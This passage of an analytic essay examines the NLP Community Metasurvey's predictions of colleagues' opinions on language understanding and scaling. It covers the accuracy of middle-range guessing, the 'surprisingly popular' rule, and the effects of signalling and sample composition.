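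Confidence thus appears to have fallen steeply if we compare the 2022 result with the questionnaire's question on intelligence, but to have risen if we use the same questionnaire's list of missing abilities. Neither comparison measures a trend, which would require putting the same statements to a new sample of recent ACL authors, recruited in much the same way. With about 300 answers in each survey, random variation alone could produce a difference of up to about 8 points, so only a larger shift would be good evidence that opinion had changed.

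## What researchers guessed about their colleagues

Respondents guessed, on average, that 49% of their colleagues would accept the text-only statement, and 51% actually did. Michael et al. take this as a sign that researchers know how divided their field is. But guesses could also average close to 50% if many respondents had no idea what their colleagues thought.

### Predicted and actual rates

The authors computed the predicted rate for a statement by averaging the midpoints of the ranges that respondents chose. For example, if 20 people out of 100 choose 20–40%, 50 choose 40–60% and 30 choose 60–80%, the predicted rate is

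(20 × 30% + 50 × 50% + 30 × 70%) / 100 = 52%

The table compares predicted and actual rates for the three statements on understanding and for the statement on scaling.

| Statement | Predicted | Actual | Actual minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | 49% | 51% | +2 |
| Multimodal | 60% | 67% | +7 |
| Measurement | 47% | 36% | −11 |
| Scaling up existing techniques will practically solve any important problem | 47% | 17% | −30 |

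Respondents correctly expected the multimodal statement to be more popular than the text-only one, but they underestimated the difference. They expected the measurement statement to be almost as popular as the text-only one, but it was much less popular.

Respondents overestimated their colleagues' belief in scaling by 30 points, the largest error in the survey. Michael and colleagues suggest that the public discussion of ever-larger models did not reflect what most of the field thought. Respondents may also have assumed that the same enthusiasts believed both in scaling and that a text-only model could understand language, since they expected about equal support for the two views. In fact, three times as many respondents accepted the claim about understanding as believed in scaling.

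### The "known controversy" reading

Michael and colleagues call language understanding a "known controversy". They interpret the results as showing that the field is evenly split and that researchers know this. Now that the results are public, researchers can also know that their colleagues are aware of the split.

Some NLP researchers find it obvious that language models understand language, and others find it obvious that this is impossible in principle. Michael and colleagues advise against using either view as a premise when addressing a broad NLP audience, because many readers will reject it. They expect careful discussion of the issue to achieve more.

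This advice depends only on the actual split in opinion, so it would be sound even if every guess had been wrong. The guesses help us judge whether writers already knew they had to argue their case.

Respondents may not have known that the field was evenly split, even though their guesses averaged 49%. If everyone chose 40–60%, the predicted rate would be 50%. It would also be 50% if half of the respondents chose 20–40% and the other half chose 60–80%. In the second case, nobody would expect an even split, and the two halves would disagree about which answer was the majority view. Each half could then write papers that take its own answer for granted.

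The published charts show the distribution of guesses only as grey bars without numbers. Michael and colleagues add that guesses were distributed similarly for the text-only and measurement statements, and that guesses about scaling varied widely.

The average guess can be close even when many individual guesses are far off. On another of the survey's topics, whether governments should regulate NLP systems, respondents predicted on average that 35% of their colleagues would agree, and 41% did. Yet 31% of respondents had guessed that no more than a fifth would.

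### Guessing near the middle

Michael and colleagues noticed that hardly any issue was more divisive than respondents had expected. They suggest that social media may make the field look more divided than it is, or that people who are unsure may guess near the middle.

Someone who has no idea what colleagues think has good reason to choose 40–60%, because that answer can't be very far off. If many people do this, predicted rates move towards 50% on every statement, so the predictions look well informed when opinion is evenly divided. The errors on the other two statements about understanding fit this explanation, since both predicted rates were closer to 50% than the actual rates were.

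A predicted rate near 50% was weak evidence that opinion was divided. The predicted rate was between 45% and 55% for nine of the survey's 32 statements, but the actual rates for those nine ranged from 17% to 82%. Only two of them, including the text-only statement, were within 10 points of the prediction. By contrast, 82% agreed that NLP should give more priority to insights from other fields, although the predicted rate was 53% and only 11% of respondents had chosen the correct range.

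More confident respondents did not guess more accurately. At the end of the questionnaire, respondents rated their overall confidence in their guesses, and Michael and colleagues compare the groups' errors in their preprint. The "completely confident" group, about 15 people, did worst, missing by an average of 20.9 percentage points. The "slightly confident" group did best, missing by 18.5 points, even though its members skipped fewer of the predictions.

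Someone who knew nothing about the field and chose 40–60% for every statement would miss by 1 point on the text-only statement, 17 on the multimodal one, 14 on the measurement one and 33 on scaling. Across all 32 statements, this person would miss by about 16.6 points on average, which is better than even the best group did. Michael and colleagues did not make this calculation. Someone who always chose the correct range would still miss by about 5 points, because the midpoint is rarely the exact rate.

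The comparison is approximate because the preprint does not give its error formula. The error is presumably the average absolute difference between the midpoint of each guessed range and the actual rate.

The guesses were somewhat informative when averaged, because averaging cancels many individual errors. The 32 predicted rates were off by about 12 percentage points on average, which is more accurate than always guessing 50%, and 25 of them were on the same side of 50% as the actual rates. As a group, respondents had a rough sense of which opinions were popular, but they underestimated how large the majorities were.

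The researchers' guesses were too rough to show that they knew how the field was split on the text-only statement. They may well have known, since the debate was well known in the field, but the predicted rate of 49% is weak evidence that they did.

Publishing the full distribution of guesses would only partly settle the matter. Even if most people had chosen 40–60%, some might have believed that the field was evenly split, while others might have chosen the middle because they didn't know. A confidence rating for each guess would have helped distinguish the two groups, but respondents gave only one rating for the whole questionnaire.

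### Answers that were more popular than predicted

When a survey collects both opinions and predictions, its results can be used to find the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed choosing this answer, which is sometimes right when the majority is wrong.

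One of their examples is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people they asked said yes, perhaps because it is a large and historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this tend to answer no themselves but predict that most others will answer yes.

Suppose that 60% of people would answer yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. People know both figures but are unsure which case is true, so they predict a figure in between, such as 75%. In fact, 60% answer yes, so "no" gets 40% of the answers instead of the predicted 25%, and the rule correctly selects it.

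Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote.

Applied to the three statements on understanding, the rule gives these results:

- On the text-only statement, "agree" was 2 points more popular than predicted.
- On the multimodal statement, "agree" was 7 points more popular than predicted.
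- On the measurement statement, "disagree" was 11 points more popular than predicted, at 64% against 53%.

The 2-point difference is negligible. It is well within the margin of error, and roughly reweighting the text-only result by region, to 46%, would reverse the difference if the guesses stayed the same.

The rule selects the majority answer on all three statements, and predictions near 50% make this more likely. If everyone predicts 50%, any majority answer is more popular than predicted. The economist Aurelien Baillon raised this problem in a news article published by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge it too, and one of their studies shows the effect. Most predictions on the general knowledge questions were close to an even split, and the rule reduced errors by only 14%, compared with 48% on the state capitals questions.

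Michael and colleagues do not treat surprisingly popular answers as evidence of the truth. They note that the rule of choosing such answers improves on a majority vote for factual questions that only a well-informed minority can answer. But many of the survey's statements are about what people ought to do. For example, the rule selects "agree" on government regulation, because 41% agreed and the prediction was 35%, but this can't show that governments should regulate NLP systems. Other statements are forecasts, and the rule has had more mixed results in tests on forecasts.

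The text-only statement is neither a value judgement nor a forecast. Prelec and colleagues believe that their rule can also handle claims nobody can verify, such as how history might have gone differently. But their theory assumes that people know how others would answer in each possible case. Respondents would need to know what share of researchers would agree with the statement if a text-only model could understand language, and what share would agree if none could. It is hard to see how anyone could know either figure. The theory also assumes that everyone is answering the same question, but the survey let each respondent choose a definition of "understand".

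### Signalling and the imagined field

Michael and colleagues think that answers are partly signals. If so, the actual rates of agreement reflect more than belief, because respondents may also be judging what is worth saying given what the field already takes for granted. For example, a researcher who is almost undecided about the text-only statement might agree with it to push back against colleagues who, in their view, dismiss language models too quickly.

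Michael and colleagues argue that comparing actual with predicted rates is still meaningful, because signalling should affect both equally. The wording of the meta-questions supports this argument, since respondents had to predict how many colleagues would mark "agree" or "weakly agree", and an accurate prediction had to allow for signalling. The argument is weaker if some respondents instead predicted what their colleagues privately believe, because those predictions would not account for signalling.

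The argument also does not help when a respondent pictured a different group from the one that answered. Respondents were asked to make predictions about the whole target population, but the survey's rates come from 327 volunteers, most of them in the United States. If the true rate in that population for the text-only statement was 46%, someone who predicted 46% would appear to be 5 points too low.

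Michael and colleagues recognise this problem for industry researchers. Respondents may have expected more of them to take part than did, which could explain some of the errors on statements about private firms and scaling. The survey did not ask respondents who they thought the other participants were, so Michael and colleagues can't test this explanation.

The published figures give some idea of how large such an effect could be. On whether private firms have too much influence over the field, 82% of academics agreed, compared with 58% of people in industry. That was the strongest link in the survey between a demographic group and an opinion. Someone who imagined that half of the participants worked in industry, when only 22% did, would expect an agreement rate about 7 points too low:

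(0.50 − 0.22) × (82 − 58) ≈ 7

A mistake of this size could account for the whole 7-point error on the multimodal statement, but not for the 30-point error on scaling. The 11-point error on the measurement statement is harder to judge. Picturing too many men can't fully explain it, because the predicted 47% is higher than even the 43% of men who agreed. Guessing near the middle could explain it, which would mean that many respondents had no firm belief about what their colleagues thought.

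The average guess for the text-only statement could have been accurate by accident. Agreement was about twice as high in the United States as in Europe. If respondents pictured the colleagues they knew best, Americans would have guessed high and Europeans low, and the guesses could have averaged close to 50% even though few people expected an even split. Comparing American and European guesses would test this, but the paper does not report them separately.
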